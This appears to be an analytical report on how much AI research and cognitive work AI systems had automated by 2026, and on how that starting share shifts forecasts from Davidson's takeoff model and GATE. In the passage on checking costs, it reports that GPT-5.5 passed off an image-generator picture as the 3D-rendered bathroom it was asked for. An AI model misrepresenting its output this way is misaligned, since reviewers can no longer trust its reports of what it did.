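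The starting share still matters to this condition. If we ignore computing power and use METR's rule, raising research effort by 15 percent from a share of 24 percent means automating another 10 percent of all research tasks. From a share of 80 percent, it means automating less than another 3 percent. One more point of capability may therefore easily produce this gain from the higher share even if it can't from the lower one.

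### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. That share was in the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and ignores quality.

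The two figures together show why the share of code written by AI can't measure how much labour AI has replaced. "More than 80 percent" could mean just over 80 percent or 95 percent. If total code output is eight times what it was, people write about 1.6 times as much code by hand as before in the first case, and 0.4 times as much in the second.

In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". It rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

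Work led by AI is a stricter category than work in which AI takes part. The share of led work was under 1 percent in February, yet in a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent said that Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, let them produce about four times as much. When a piece of work moves from mostly assisted to just barely led, it counts in full towards the share of led work, even if AI saves hardly any more labour on it than before. The share of led work can therefore rise much faster than the labour saved.

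OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The announcement describes what the system can do but does not give the share of research that has been automated.

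OpenAI's spending is somewhat more informative. Willison (2026) reproduces a company chart that shows daily AI spending for the median researcher rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The Decoder describes a test in which METR priced human research at $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. On those numbers, AI accounts for about a third of the combined cost of researchers and their AI.

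Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends efficiently, an input's share of cost equals the percentage gain in output from using 1 percent more of that input. Ten percent more AI work would then add about 3 percent to what researchers and AI produce together. The true figure is probably lower, since OpenAI's researchers are likely to cost far more than 150 dollars an hour.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also reported in July that the fraction of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The starting level isn't given, so the fraction could have risen from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.3 to 30 percent.

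### From code to research

Coding is only part of AI research. Researchers also choose questions, design experiments, wait for results and work out what they mean. If coding takes up a fraction *c* of their working time and a fraction *a* of it becomes free, the same research takes 1 − *ca* of the old time, and the speed-up is

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{1-ca}$$

If coding is 30 percent of the work and 80 percent of it becomes free, the total speeds up by

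$$\frac{1}{1-0.3\times0.8}=\frac{1}{1-0.24}\approx1.3$$

If coding takes up 30 percent of research time, AI that writes 80 percent of the code may do 24 percent of the research. Even if coding took no time at all, research would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

In practice, people still have to spend time telling the AI what code they want and checking what it produces. If that takes a quarter of the time they would have spent writing the code, the speed-up falls to about 1.2.

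The formula's estimate may also be too low. It assumes that each research result needs as much code as before, so code output should also have risen only 1.3-fold, but Anthropic's rose eightfold. Now that code takes less effort to write, researchers may be using more of it to save other work, for example by running an extra experiment instead of spending days deciding whether it was worthwhile.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR giving his own opinion, estimates the speed-up from the amount of code. If coding and other work have an elasticity of substitution of one, and coding used to take half of a researcher's time, then eight times as much code makes a researcher

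$$8^{0.5}\approx2.8$$

times as productive. The answer hardly depends on the elasticity, and stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for values from 0.5 to 2. A low elasticity would mean that extra code is worth little, but then researchers would have spent less time coding, and AI must have made coding extremely fast for output to rise eightfold. These two effects nearly cancel out.

The estimate depends much more on how much time coding took and on how useful the new code is. If coding took 30 percent of the time, as in the first example, the speed-up is 1.9. AI may also write more lines than a person would to do the same thing. In an early METR experiment, developers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by the middle estimate, 1.83, leaves a 4.4-fold increase and a speed-up of 1.6.

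Some of the new code also does things nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa's colleagues, for instance, have used AI to build a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. One version of his model, which assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, gives a speed-up of 2.3 to 2.7. His central estimate is 2.5, which by METR's rule is equivalent to automating 60 percent of research labour. Others at METR disagree with him.

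### Anthropic's pace of progress

Anthropic found a much smaller effect on its overall progress. Kwa reports that the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview put the acceleration "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling". Most of the speedup was in engineering, with much less in research judgment.

This is compatible with a large share of automated labour, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a formula from Greenblatt in which the overall pace is

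$$\text{pace}=(\text{labour speed-up})^{0.55}\times(\text{growth in computing})^{0.45}$$

With computing held fixed, labour has to become 3.5 times as productive for the pace to double, which is equivalent to automating 72 percent of research labour. If "well short" means at most 1.5 times the old pace, which is a guess, then labour is at most 2.1 times as productive and at most 52 percent of it is automated.

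The fourfold speed-up in Anthropic's poll does not fit this finding, because it would make the pace 2.1 times as fast. Either the staff overestimated their gains, as Anthropic believes, or labour matters less than the formula implies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up only about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If labour's exponent were also a third, labour would have to become eight times as productive to double the pace, so Anthropic's finding would rule out very little.

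Anthropic imagines a future in which people spend most of their time on the "single-digit fraction" of work that consists of setting direction, while Claude handles the rest. If AI did 90 percent of the labour, researchers would be ten times as productive and the overall pace would be about 3.5 times as fast, which was far from the case at Anthropic in April.

### Outside tests

Independent measurements generally show smaller effects than the companies' employees report. In METR's randomised experiment of early 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. A later METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Technical workers in a METR survey published in May 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2. Not all of them are AI researchers,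 and the survey has the same weakness as Anthropic's poll, because people estimate their own gains.

METR has also tested whether AI can improve a training method without help. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and let each spend up to $10,000. According to The Decoder, the models made only small contributions. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1 percent improvement.

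Anthropic's results on a similar task look far better. Its researchers ask each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, and Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speed-up. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. But Anthropic's code still has many easy improvements left, whereas the speedrun contestants had already found most of the easy improvements to theirs.

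In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot's early results can be impressive because it takes the low-hanging fruit. Counting an AI agent's successful contributions would then overstate how much of the remaining research AI can do.

The benefit of those contributions can also be limited. Suppose two steps in training use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power for that step to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce spurts of progress that end when the unimproved step becomes the bottleneck.

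### Choosing a number

METR's rule can put the estimates on a common scale by treating any saving of research labour as if AI had fully automated part of the work.

| Evidence | Speed-up of research labour | Equivalent share of research labour |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's doubling of coding speed, if coding is 30% of research | 1.2 | 15% |
| 80% of coding becomes free, if coding is 30% of research | 1.3 | 24% |
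| Work that Claude leads, if it needed no supervision | 1.4 | 26% |
| Greenblatt's estimate | 1.7 | 41% |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 60% |
| Anthropic's poll | 4 | 75% |

A share of 25 to 40 percent seems the most defensible for a leading AI company in mid-2026. The lowest estimate counts only coding, although AI also helps to design and run experiments. The highest estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding about its own pace. Kwa's estimate depends on the new code being nearly as useful as the old.

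This range measures labour saved, including work in which AI only assists. A model that counts only research AI does without supervision would need a much lower number, and none of the published figures provides one. The range also comes from a few companies that have the best AI and use it heavily. Davidson's model needs separate worldwide shares for software and hardware research, and none of these measurements covers people who design chips.

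Better data would not be hard to collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, and what fraction of technical advances AI produces. To find out how much labour matters compared with computing power, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

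## Have the models of 2024 to 2026 passed low thresholds?

By 2026, AI had automated more than 1 percent of cognitive tasks by almost any definition. People used it on more than 20 percent of those tasks, but it took part in far less than 20 percent of the actual work. It is still unclear whether AI could readily automate 20 percent, Davidson's milestone. It probably could not if it has to work without a person checking it, but it may already be able to if saving part of a person's time is enough.

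### How much work each threshold represents

The thresholds are easier to judge as sums of money. American workers earn about $18 trillion a year. If cognitive occupations' share of pay equals their share of employment, they earn about $11.2 trillion of that. Epoch AI counts around 1.7 million American software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, or about $226 billion a year. If AI did all of this work, it would have automated 2 percent of cognitive tasks by value. Writing jobs would add another 0.2 percent.

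The last column below uses Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's estimate that 40.2 percent of labour time goes to digital tasks within AI's abilities. As before, these tasks stand in for text-based work, and all of them count as cognitive.

| Share of cognitive tasks | American pay per year | Compared with all software engineers' pay | Text-based tasks that AI must do reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $110 billion | half | 1.6% |
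| 5% | $560 billion | 2.5 times | 8% |
| 10% | $1.1 trillion | 5 times | 16% |
| 20% | $2.2 trillion | 10 times | 31% |

### The answer for each meaning of "automated"

The first row of the next table covers all tasks, including those that machines took over long ago, while the other rows cover tasks in American cognitive occupations.

| Meaning of "automated" | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any machine performs the task | **Passed:** all four. Machines did 81% of tasks in 2023 | **Passed:** all four. The share has risen for decades |
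| AI could readily automate the task | **Undecided:** 1%, 5%. **Not passed:** 10%, 20%. Little automation followed | **Passed:** 1%. **Undecided:** 5%, 10%, 20%. High average success, unknown reliability |
| People use AI on the task | **Passed:** 1%, 5%. **Undecided:** 10%, 20%. Use on a quarter of tasks in 36% of jobs | **Passed:** all four. Observed exposure is 22% |
| Task instances done with AI | **Undecided:** 1%, 5%. **Not passed:** 10%, 20%. Fewer users than in 2026 | **Passed:** 1%. **Undecided:** 5%, 10%. **Not passed:** 20%. Estimates run from 2% to 13% |
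| Task instances that AI does alone | **Undecided:** 1%. **Not passed:** 5%, 10%, 20%. Less use than in 2026 | **Undecided:** 1%, 5%. **Not passed:** 10%, 20%. Estimates run from 0.2% to 6% |

AI passes the 1 percent threshold on Davidson's test in 2026 because it needs to be reliable on only about one in 64 text-based tasks. Its average success rate is above 70 percent, so it would be very surprising if it were not reliable on at least that share.

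Davidson's one-year condition also lets us check in hindsight how much AI could readily automate in 2024. If it was 10 percent of cognitive tasks, any firm that made this a priority could have automated them by the end of 2025. Yet by mid-2026, even with much better models, AI did at most about 6 percent of cognitive work on its own. Many firms had other priorities, so this isn't conclusive, but it makes 10 percent unlikely for 2024.

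The figures for what AI does alone are the least certain. The 6 percent figure is based on the assumption that AI takes part in 8 percent of all work and does half of that alone. The 0.2 percent figure is based on the assumption that it takes part in 1.4 percent and does only a tenth of that alone. A Google report from July 2026, quoted in Wolf Street's *AI May Not Cause Total Jobs Armageddon Afterall* (2026), gives some support to the lower assumption. Google classified only a small amount of AI use at work as aimed at automation. Most AI use was for drafting, reviewing, brainstorming and looking things up.

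### How the denominator decides the result

To convert a share of all tasks into a share of cognitive tasks, divide by the cognitive share of work:

$$s_{\text{cognitive}}=\frac{\varphi\,s_{\text{all}}}{0.624}$$

Here φ (phi), the fraction of AI's tasks that belong to cognitive occupations, is close to one. The Anthropic Institute's affected share of 14 percent becomes about 22 percent, and its performed share of 1.4 percent becomes 2.2 percent. The same paper therefore supports both a share above 20 percent and a share barely above 2 percent.

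The 22 percent is close enough to the 20 percent threshold that a broader count of cognitive work can reverse the result. Davidson's definition of cognitive work includes the thinking part of physical jobs. If half of the work in occupations not already counted as cognitive meets this definition, cognitive work rises from 62.4 to 81 percent of all work, and the share of it affected by AI falls below 20 percent.

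| Denominator | Affected share | Performed share |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in cognitive occupations | 22% | 2.2% |
| The same, plus half of the work in other occupations | 17% | 1.7% |
| All tasks that people do | 14% | 1.4% |
| All tasks, including those machines already do | 2.7% | 0.3% |

The last row assumes that people do 19 percent of all tasks, as in Jones and Tonetti's count. Korinek and colleagues consider their 14 percent conservative, partly because the data are from late 2025, so the true affected share may exceed 20 percent in the second row too. The performed share is far below 20 percent with every denominator in the table.

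### What researchers have said

Few researchers have said outright whether AI has passed one of these thresholds. Davidson put AI below 1 percent in 2023, and in his summary for Open Philanthropy he warned that the percentage would be hard to measure. GATE's 10 percent and the 2.5 percent of AI research tasks in the update of Davidson's model are starting assumptions, not measurements of current AI. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) discusses the sharp rise in the number of freelance projects that AI can complete, which is evidence about capability but not an estimate of AI's share of all work.

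The most specific negative judgment comes from the Epoch AI researcher whose three work tasks AI agents failed in early 2026. The researcher gave AI a 10 percent chance of rebuilding the GATE website properly by the end of the year, a 5 percent chance of writing a publishable article, and a 10 percent chance of copying one to the newsletter site. The researcher expected AI to reach even odds of doing these tasks between late 2027 and early 2029, and also expected to move on to other work once it could do them. Moving on to other work is a good reason to doubt that the job will disappear, but it doesn't count against Davidson's milestone, because his task weights are fixed in 2020.

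The American public is more divided. In the survey by Korinek and colleagues, which listed eight tasks, 53 percent of adults said AI can already write routine business emails and documents as well as a skilled professional, and 24 percent said it can build a working software product. Korinek and colleagues convert the answers into a share of knowledge work, counting all eight tasks as 95 percent and each one as about 12 percent. Anyone who thinks AI can already do two of the tasks therefore puts the share above 20 percent. The scale is crude because it gives writing business emails the same weight as making a Nobel-level discovery.

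### The case that AI has passed 20 percent

The argument for a passed milestone has three premises: AI does well on tests, firms can adopt it quickly, and its price is falling. The tests and prices both matter for profitability. Suppose a person would charge *V* for a task, an AI attempt costs *c* and checking it costs *k*. AI succeeds with probability *p*, and after a failure the person does the task from scratch. Using AI is then profitable if

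$$c+k<p\,V$$

If a written task takes a person 90 minutes at 50 dollars an hour, *V* is 75 dollars. If checking takes a fifth of that time, *k* is 15 dollars. With a success rate of 70 percent, the expected benefit is 52.50 dollars, which leaves 37.50 dollars after checking, so AI is worth using at any price below that. A single written answer normally costs far less. Many text-based tasks would therefore meet the profitability condition at today's prices, and further price cuts would hardly matter.

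In this example, AI saves half of the labour. Text-based tasks make up about 64 percent of cognitive work, so halving the labour they take would save about 32 percent of cognitive work, well past the 20 percent milestone. But Mertens and colleagues supplied all the necessary information in their prompts, and a firm would have to gather it. If gathering it takes more than about 17 of the original 90 minutes (19 percent), the saving falls below the milestone.

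GDPval, where AI matched experts, has similar hidden requirements. According to Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree*, an earlier result close to parity depended on detailed task specifications, multiple attempts and time for human review. Connecting AI to a firm's records counts as part of the one-year setup if it only has to be done once, but writing a detailed specification is recurring work if every new task needs one.

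The evidence on adoption is strongest for small jobs. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports that the data firm Vollna studied more than 2.2 million projects posted on the freelance platform Upwork in 2025. Postings for writing fell by 32 percent and those for translation by 20 percent. A client who asks AI to translate a document doesn't have to spend a year reorganising first, and doesn't post the job. Upwork also says AI has reduced demand for contracts worth 500 dollars or less.

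These figures support the one-year condition for self-contained work, but they don't show how much of the decline AI caused. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3 percent while the whole market fell by 19.1 percent, and a weak market may explain part of both declines. Some demand has also moved to new work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork in November 2026, reports that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours.

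The case is much weaker if "automate" means that nobody checks the result. AI would then have to be reliable on 31 percent of text-based tasks. Mertens and colleagues find that AI improves gradually across many tasks (a "rising tide") and see little evidence of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. If success rates are fairly even across tasks, an average of 70 percent means there are few tasks on which AI almost never fails.

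The same pattern could bring AI past the milestone quickly later on. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most text-based tasks by 2030. If reliable means succeeding at least 95 percent of the time, an average of *A* guarantees that the share of reliable tasks, *r*, is at least

$$r\ge\frac{A-0.95}{0.05}$$

If AI averages 97 percent across the tasks, it must be reliable on at least 40 percent of them, which is more than the milestone requires. With an average of 88 percent, it might not be reliable on any of them.

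### The case against

AI still fails on most whole projects. Its best result on the Remote Labor Index is 15.8 percent, and the Center for AI Safety says a client would not accept any of the three Fable 5 projects it shows as examples. An earlier score for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the American government restricted access to the model before evaluators had finished. The Decoder reports that the score would still have been 14.6 percent if all the missing projects had failed.

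At the spending limit of 150 dollars, Fable 5's attempts cost more on average than they are worth. If an attempt cost 40 percent less, its expected value would exceed its cost by about 10 dollars, which would pay for only a few minutes of a professional's time to check the work.

However, failure on projects is weaker evidence against the milestone than it looks, because Davidson counts tasks rather than whole projects. AI may write a good script for an advertisement and still fail the project because the animation is poor. If a person can do the animation instead, the script counts as an automated task. The index also covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, and Scale Labs excluded projects that require direct contact with clients.

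The time needed to check AI's work is a more serious objection. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. A reviewer could discover this only by opening the 3D model. Firms can't yet hand the checking to AI, because the Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted far too many projects. In the 90-minute example, AI saves less than 31 percent of the labour if checking takes more than about 35 minutes, and it stops being profitable at about 63 minutes, even if the AI itself is free.

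The argument that some work must stay human is only a weak reason to doubt the 20 percent milestone. A task fails Davidson's test if a firm can't legally hand it to AI within a year. But Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's estimate of the work within AI's reach already leaves out such tasks, and it is still about three times what the milestone requires. Legal barriers matter much more for full automation.

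Davidson's milestone also requires enough chips to run AI on all these tasks worldwide. If American proportions hold worldwide, people earn about 7.4 trillion dollars a year for a fifth of cognitive work. At a tenth of the wage, using AI for that work would cost 740 billion dollars a year, about seven times the current combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A chip shortage could delay the milestone even if developers moved chips from research to customers.

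### Customer support under Davidson's test

Customer support is a useful example because it combines simple questions with decisions that can be expensive to get wrong. Suppose a person handles a case for 4 dollars and AI handles it for 40 cents. AI resolves 70 percent of cases, and people deal with the rest. Nobody checks each answer, so some mistakes reach the customer. If *e* is the share of cases with such a mistake and *D* is the extra damage from each, AI is profitable when

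$$0.40+e\,D<0.70\times4$$

AI is therefore profitable only if the expected damage is less than 2.40 dollars per case. If 2 percent of cases contain such a mistake, that means each mistake must cost less than 120 dollars. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Task | Ready within a year? | Profitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering routine questions | Yes, if the firm has written answers | Yes, since mistakes are usually cheap |
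| Reporting the status of an order | Yes, once AI can read the order system | Yes, for the same reason |
| Granting refunds | Probably, with spending limits and a record of decisions | Not if a typical mistake costs 200 dollars, unless fewer than 1.2% of cases go wrong |
| Resolving unusual complaints | Doubtful, if staff rely on unwritten rules | Doubtful, since AI would resolve fewer cases |

If the first two tasks take up half of the working day, AI could easily automate half of the occupation. Studies of customer support have found productivity gains of 14 to 15 percent, which save only about 13 percent of working time. But these gains are weak evidence of how many cases AI could handle without an agent.

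Stanford HAI reports that a third of surveyed organisations expect AI to reduce their workforce within a year, with some of the largest cuts expected in service operations. That timeframe matches Davidson's one-year period, but in nearly all business functions the expected cuts exceed those that organisations have made.

### What would settle the undecided cells

Researchers could start the measurements for most of these questions now. The exception is Davidson's test for 2026, because a full trial of the one-year condition would not finish until late 2027.

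| Undecided cell | Observation that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Could readily automate, 2024: 1% and 5% | Repeated runs of 2024 models on a pay-weighted sample of tasks, counting those they almost never fail and could do profitably |
| Could readily automate, 2026: 5%, 10% and 20% | The same test with current models, and a trial in which firms make automation a priority for a year and record the labour still needed |
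| People use AI on the task, 2024: 10% and 20% | Claude conversations from late 2024, scored with the method that gave 22% for 2025 |
| Instances done with AI, 2024: 1% and 5% | Worker surveys from 2024 that give both the number of AI users and their hours of use |
| Instances done with AI, 2026: 5% and 10% | Work diaries that record every instance of a task and whether AI took part |
| Instances AI does alone, 2024: 1%; 2026: 1% and 5% | Company records of AI work that nobody edited or redid, as a share of all instances |

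## How far the starting share moves arrival dates

Raising the starting share from zero to 20 percent can bring full automation four years closer or leave its date unchanged. The result depends on which of the model's other numbers the modeller holds fixed and on whether AI speeds up its own development.

### A simple case without feedback

Suppose today's largest training run uses 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Suppose also that AI needs 10³² FLOP to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and 10³⁶ FLOP to do all of them. AI would then reach 20 percent in four years and full automation in eight.

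Suppose a modeller learns that today's AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks. In the original numbers, that level requires 10³² FLOP, so at least one of them is wrong. If the modeller keeps the final requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, full automation is still eight years away, and the compute gap grows from four orders of magnitude to eight. If the modeller keeps the compute gap instead, the final requirement falls to 10³² FLOP, and full automation is only four years away.

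The next table shows the same calculation for smaller shares, using the shape of Davidson's default automation curve. Holding the final requirement fixed stretches the curve so that it passes through today's share at 10²⁸ FLOP, while holding the compute gap fixed slides the whole curve to the left.

| Share of tasks today's AI can do | Years to 20%, same final requirement | Years to 100%, same final requirement | Years to 20%, same compute gap | Years to 100%, same compute gap |
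|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 8.0 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0 | 8.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

With the compute gap fixed, raising the starting share from zero to 1 percent of tasks brings full automation 2.1 years closer, slightly more than raising it from 1 to 20 percent. This is because a share of zero doesn't show how far AI is from automating its first task. In this example the distance is two orders of magnitude, but the share would also be zero if it were five.

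Which number to keep depends on the evidence for each. The final requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP comes largely from comparisons with brains and evolution, so a new measurement of today's AI does not directly contradict it. The compute gap comes from guesses about how widely tasks vary in difficulty. Neither number is well known. *GATE* allows final requirements from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a range of eight orders of magnitude, and Davidson's plausible range for the gap spans seven.

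A modeller who considers the two numbers equally uncertain and unrelated should adjust both equally. The surprise in this example is four orders of magnitude, so the final requirement would fall by two orders of magnitude, to 10³⁴ FLOP, and the gap would widen by two, to six. Full automation would then be six years away.

Davidson's view of current AI supports changing the gap more than the final requirement. He thinks AI automates its first tasks through huge advantages in speed, memory and experience, while remaining much less capable than people overall. If he is right, a high share today could mean only that many tasks suit AI unusually well, and the hardest tasks could be as far from automation as before.

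The outside analyst who updated Davidson's model instead lowered the final requirement to fit an assumption about current AI. At the update's growth rate of twelvefold a year, AI reaches the lower requirement in about five years. Reaching the original requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP would have taken more than eight years, before counting any help from AI.

### When AI speeds up its own development

If AI helps with research and its success attracts investment, a higher share today brings full automation closer even when the final requirement stays the same. Davidson tried different settings in his model and found that, for a given final requirement, shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by three years. Takeoff is shorter when the compute gap is smaller, but a smaller gap also means AI becomes useful later, so progress stays at its slower, early pace for longer.

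If full automation comes three years later and takeoff is two years shorter, the 20 percent milestone must come five years later. Reversing these changes in his best-guess run would move the milestone five years earlier, from about 2039 to 2034, and full automation three years earlier, from 2044 to 2041.

A simple formula shows where such a trade-off comes from. Let *a* be the number of orders of magnitude between today's AI and the 20 percent milestone, and *b* the compute gap. Effective compute grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year before the milestone and *k* times as fast after it. The number of years to full automation is

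$$t_{100}=\frac{a}{g}+\frac{b}{k\,g}$$

If the final requirement is fixed, *a* and *b* always add up to the same total. Moving one order of magnitude from *a* to *b* then saves

$$\frac{1}{g}\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

years. Without feedback, *k* is one and nothing changes. In Davidson's trade-off, each year by which the milestone comes sooner brings full automation 0.6 years closer, so *k* is 2.5. His simulations support a similar value. Takeoff lasts about 12 years in them without AI's help and about five with it, which makes progress 2.4 times as fast. The formula is still crude, because progress in his model speeds up gradually and investment accelerates well before the milestone.

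The next table applies the formula to the simple example.

| Speed of progress after the 20% milestone | Today's AI can do no tasks | It can do 20%, same final requirement | It can do 20%, same compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8.0 years | 8.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 2.5 times as fast | 5.6 years | 3.2 years | 1.6 years |
| 5 times as fast | 4.8 years | 1.6 years | 0.8 years |

The short times in the last two columns call for some caution. If AI has already passed the milestone, today's growth of one order of magnitude a year already includes any help AI gives at that level, so multiplying that growth by 2.5 would count the help twice. If growth continued at today's pace, with the final requirement held fixed, full automation would again be eight years away.

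The pace of progress does not show whether AI has passed the milestone. Davidson expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. The twelvefold growth in the outside update is already within that range, but on Davidson's default curve, AI cannot do any tasks at its present level of effective compute.

Feedback also limits how long takeoff can last. Davidson finds it hard to make takeoff last more than ten years in his model unless full automation requires at least 10³⁸ FLOP, a hundred times his median. So if AI passed the milestone in 2026, his model would put full automation no later than about 2036, unless the requirement is that high.

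### Disputes over the compute gap

Davidson gives arguments for both a small and a large gap. Developers usually train a model three times as large on three times as much data, but a person has only one to two times as long to learn as a chimpanzee does. Tripling a model's size might therefore improve it more than evolution improved on the chimpanzee. Because developers can triple a model's size quickly, AI might go from 20 percent of tasks to all of them with little more compute.

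He finds a weakness in this argument. Like comparisons between brain size and IQ, it treats intelligence as a single scale. AI can be far better at some tasks than at others, and he notes that language models seem likely to solve some benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less training compute than others. He expects tasks across the economy to differ even more. History also supports a large gap, since people have often found simple ways to automate a lot of work without building anything intelligent.

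These arguments leave him very uncertain about how long takeoff will last. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, he thinks there is about a 15 percent chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and about a 40 percent chance that it lasts more than five years.

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that in Davidson's code, every point on the curve below 20 percent depends on the gap between the compute required for 20 percent and the compute required for the hardest tasks. Suppose a modeller raises the requirement for the hardest tasks a thousandfold, from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP, and leaves the requirement for 20 percent at 10³² FLOP. The code then lowers the start of automation from 10³⁰ to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and investment accelerates about two and a half years sooner, even though the modeller only made the hardest tasks harder to automate.

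The critic rewrote the code so that the lower points depend only on the requirement for 20 percent. With this change, the early dates stayed the same and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

According to the critic, Davidson replies that if tasks are closely bunched above 20 percent, they are probably closely bunched below it too. This is reasonable when a modeller has learned something about tasks in general. It is much less convincing when the modeller has learned something about only the hardest tasks, such as that they require a more expensive training method, because that doesn't make it easier for AI to write routine emails.

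The shape of the lower curve also affects when full automation arrives. In another test, the critic assumed that AI able to do 20 percent of tasks would need only a clever trick to do the rest, which almost eliminated the gap. Full automation came a little over a year sooner with Davidson's curve and 3.4 years sooner with the rewritten one. Both curves have the same requirements at 20 and 100 percent, so the difference of about two years comes entirely from their requirements at other points. A starting share below 20 percent falls on the lower part of the curve, which is poorly supported.

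The critic also doubts that the trade-off between takeoff and arrival date holds in the real world, because whatever makes takeoff slow might also slow AI research. To illustrate, the critic widened the gap, made it harder for research tasks to replace one another, and stopped AI from making up for a smaller training run by running longer. Takeoff slowed, and full automation came later even though the final requirement was the same.

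The critic accepts that Davidson's result follows from the model, and the objection does not refute it, because the result describes what happens when only the gap changes. But evidence about today's AI seldom concerns only one parameter, so the objection matters to anyone revising a starting share. If AI can do far more tasks than a modeller thought but research has hardly sped up, the modeller has also learned that bottlenecks in research are severe. Full automation might then be no closer than the modeller first estimated.

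In a longer review on the LessWrong forum, the reviewer questions whether compute is the right measure. The reviewer argues that developers may run short of good training data, and that the methods of 2020 could never do some tasks reliably, however much compute developers used. AI might then reach 20 percent of tasks and stay there until someone invented a new method. Takeoff could last decades even if the training run that finally succeeded was fairly small.

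Part of this objection is out of date, because the reviewer's evidence of poor reasoning came from AI systems of 2022 and 2023. Davidson's measure also allows for new methods, since effective compute includes the quality of algorithms. But his model assumes that algorithms improve smoothly in response to research spending, so it cannot represent a long wait for one essential discovery. The objection about data is harder to answer. *GATE* also omits data, and acknowledges that this could make its automation dates too early, especially for complex tasks that involve physical experiments.

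The final requirement may also change. Automation can create new work, and AI might be bad at some of it. Davidson suggests including such tasks in the requirement for full automation and making tasks less able to replace one another. The first critic objects that the requirement would then depend on when full automation arrives, which the model is supposed to estimate. This is probably a minor problem for takeoffs of a few years, because little new work would appear in that time. It becomes serious if AI reaches 20 percent long before 100 percent.

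### When investment depends on what AI earns

In GATE, a higher starting share flattens the automation curve but does not change the compute at either end. The table shows how far effective compute must grow past the point where automation begins to rise, using the defaults in *GATE*.

| Starting share | Part of initial output that running compute earns | Orders of magnitude to 20% | To 50% | To 100% |
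|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.004% | 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 0.02% | 0.7 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 0.18% | 0 | 2.2 | 5.9 |

According to *GATE*, current trends add about five orders of magnitude of compute in a decade. At that rate, starting at 10 percent automation instead of 5 means reaching 20 percent about seven months earlier and 50 percent about four months earlier. The date of full automation does not change.

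Starting at 20 percent has a much larger effect on the first milestone, but the effect is artificial because economies that start at 19 and 20 percent are practically the same. A simulation that starts at 20 percent reaches the milestone on its first day. On the same trend, one that starts at 19 percent takes about five years, because AI automates nothing new until training runs are about 230 times as large.

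These calculations use a fixed path for compute, whereas GATE's planner chooses how much to invest. Raising the starting share from 5 to 20 percent increases the initial earnings from running compute more than fortyfold under the model's formulas, as the table shows. This gives the planner more reason to buy chips early, which could make full automation arrive sooner.

The starting share probably has little effect on arrival dates. Even with a starting share of 20 percent, the compute used to run AI earns less than 0.2 percent of output. With the default share of 10 percent, the planner immediately puts about a fifth of world output into AI development, roughly a thousand times what that compute then earns. Nearly all of this investment must be aimed at future automation, so changing today's earnings should make little difference. A real investor who cannot foresee full automation would give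 today's earnings far more weight.

Another effect works in the opposite direction. Because the model adjusts general productivity to match first-year output, raising the starting share from 10 to 20 percent lowers the productivity term by about 18 percent, and it stays lower for the rest of the simulation. The economy then gets less output from the same people and machines, so it has less to invest.

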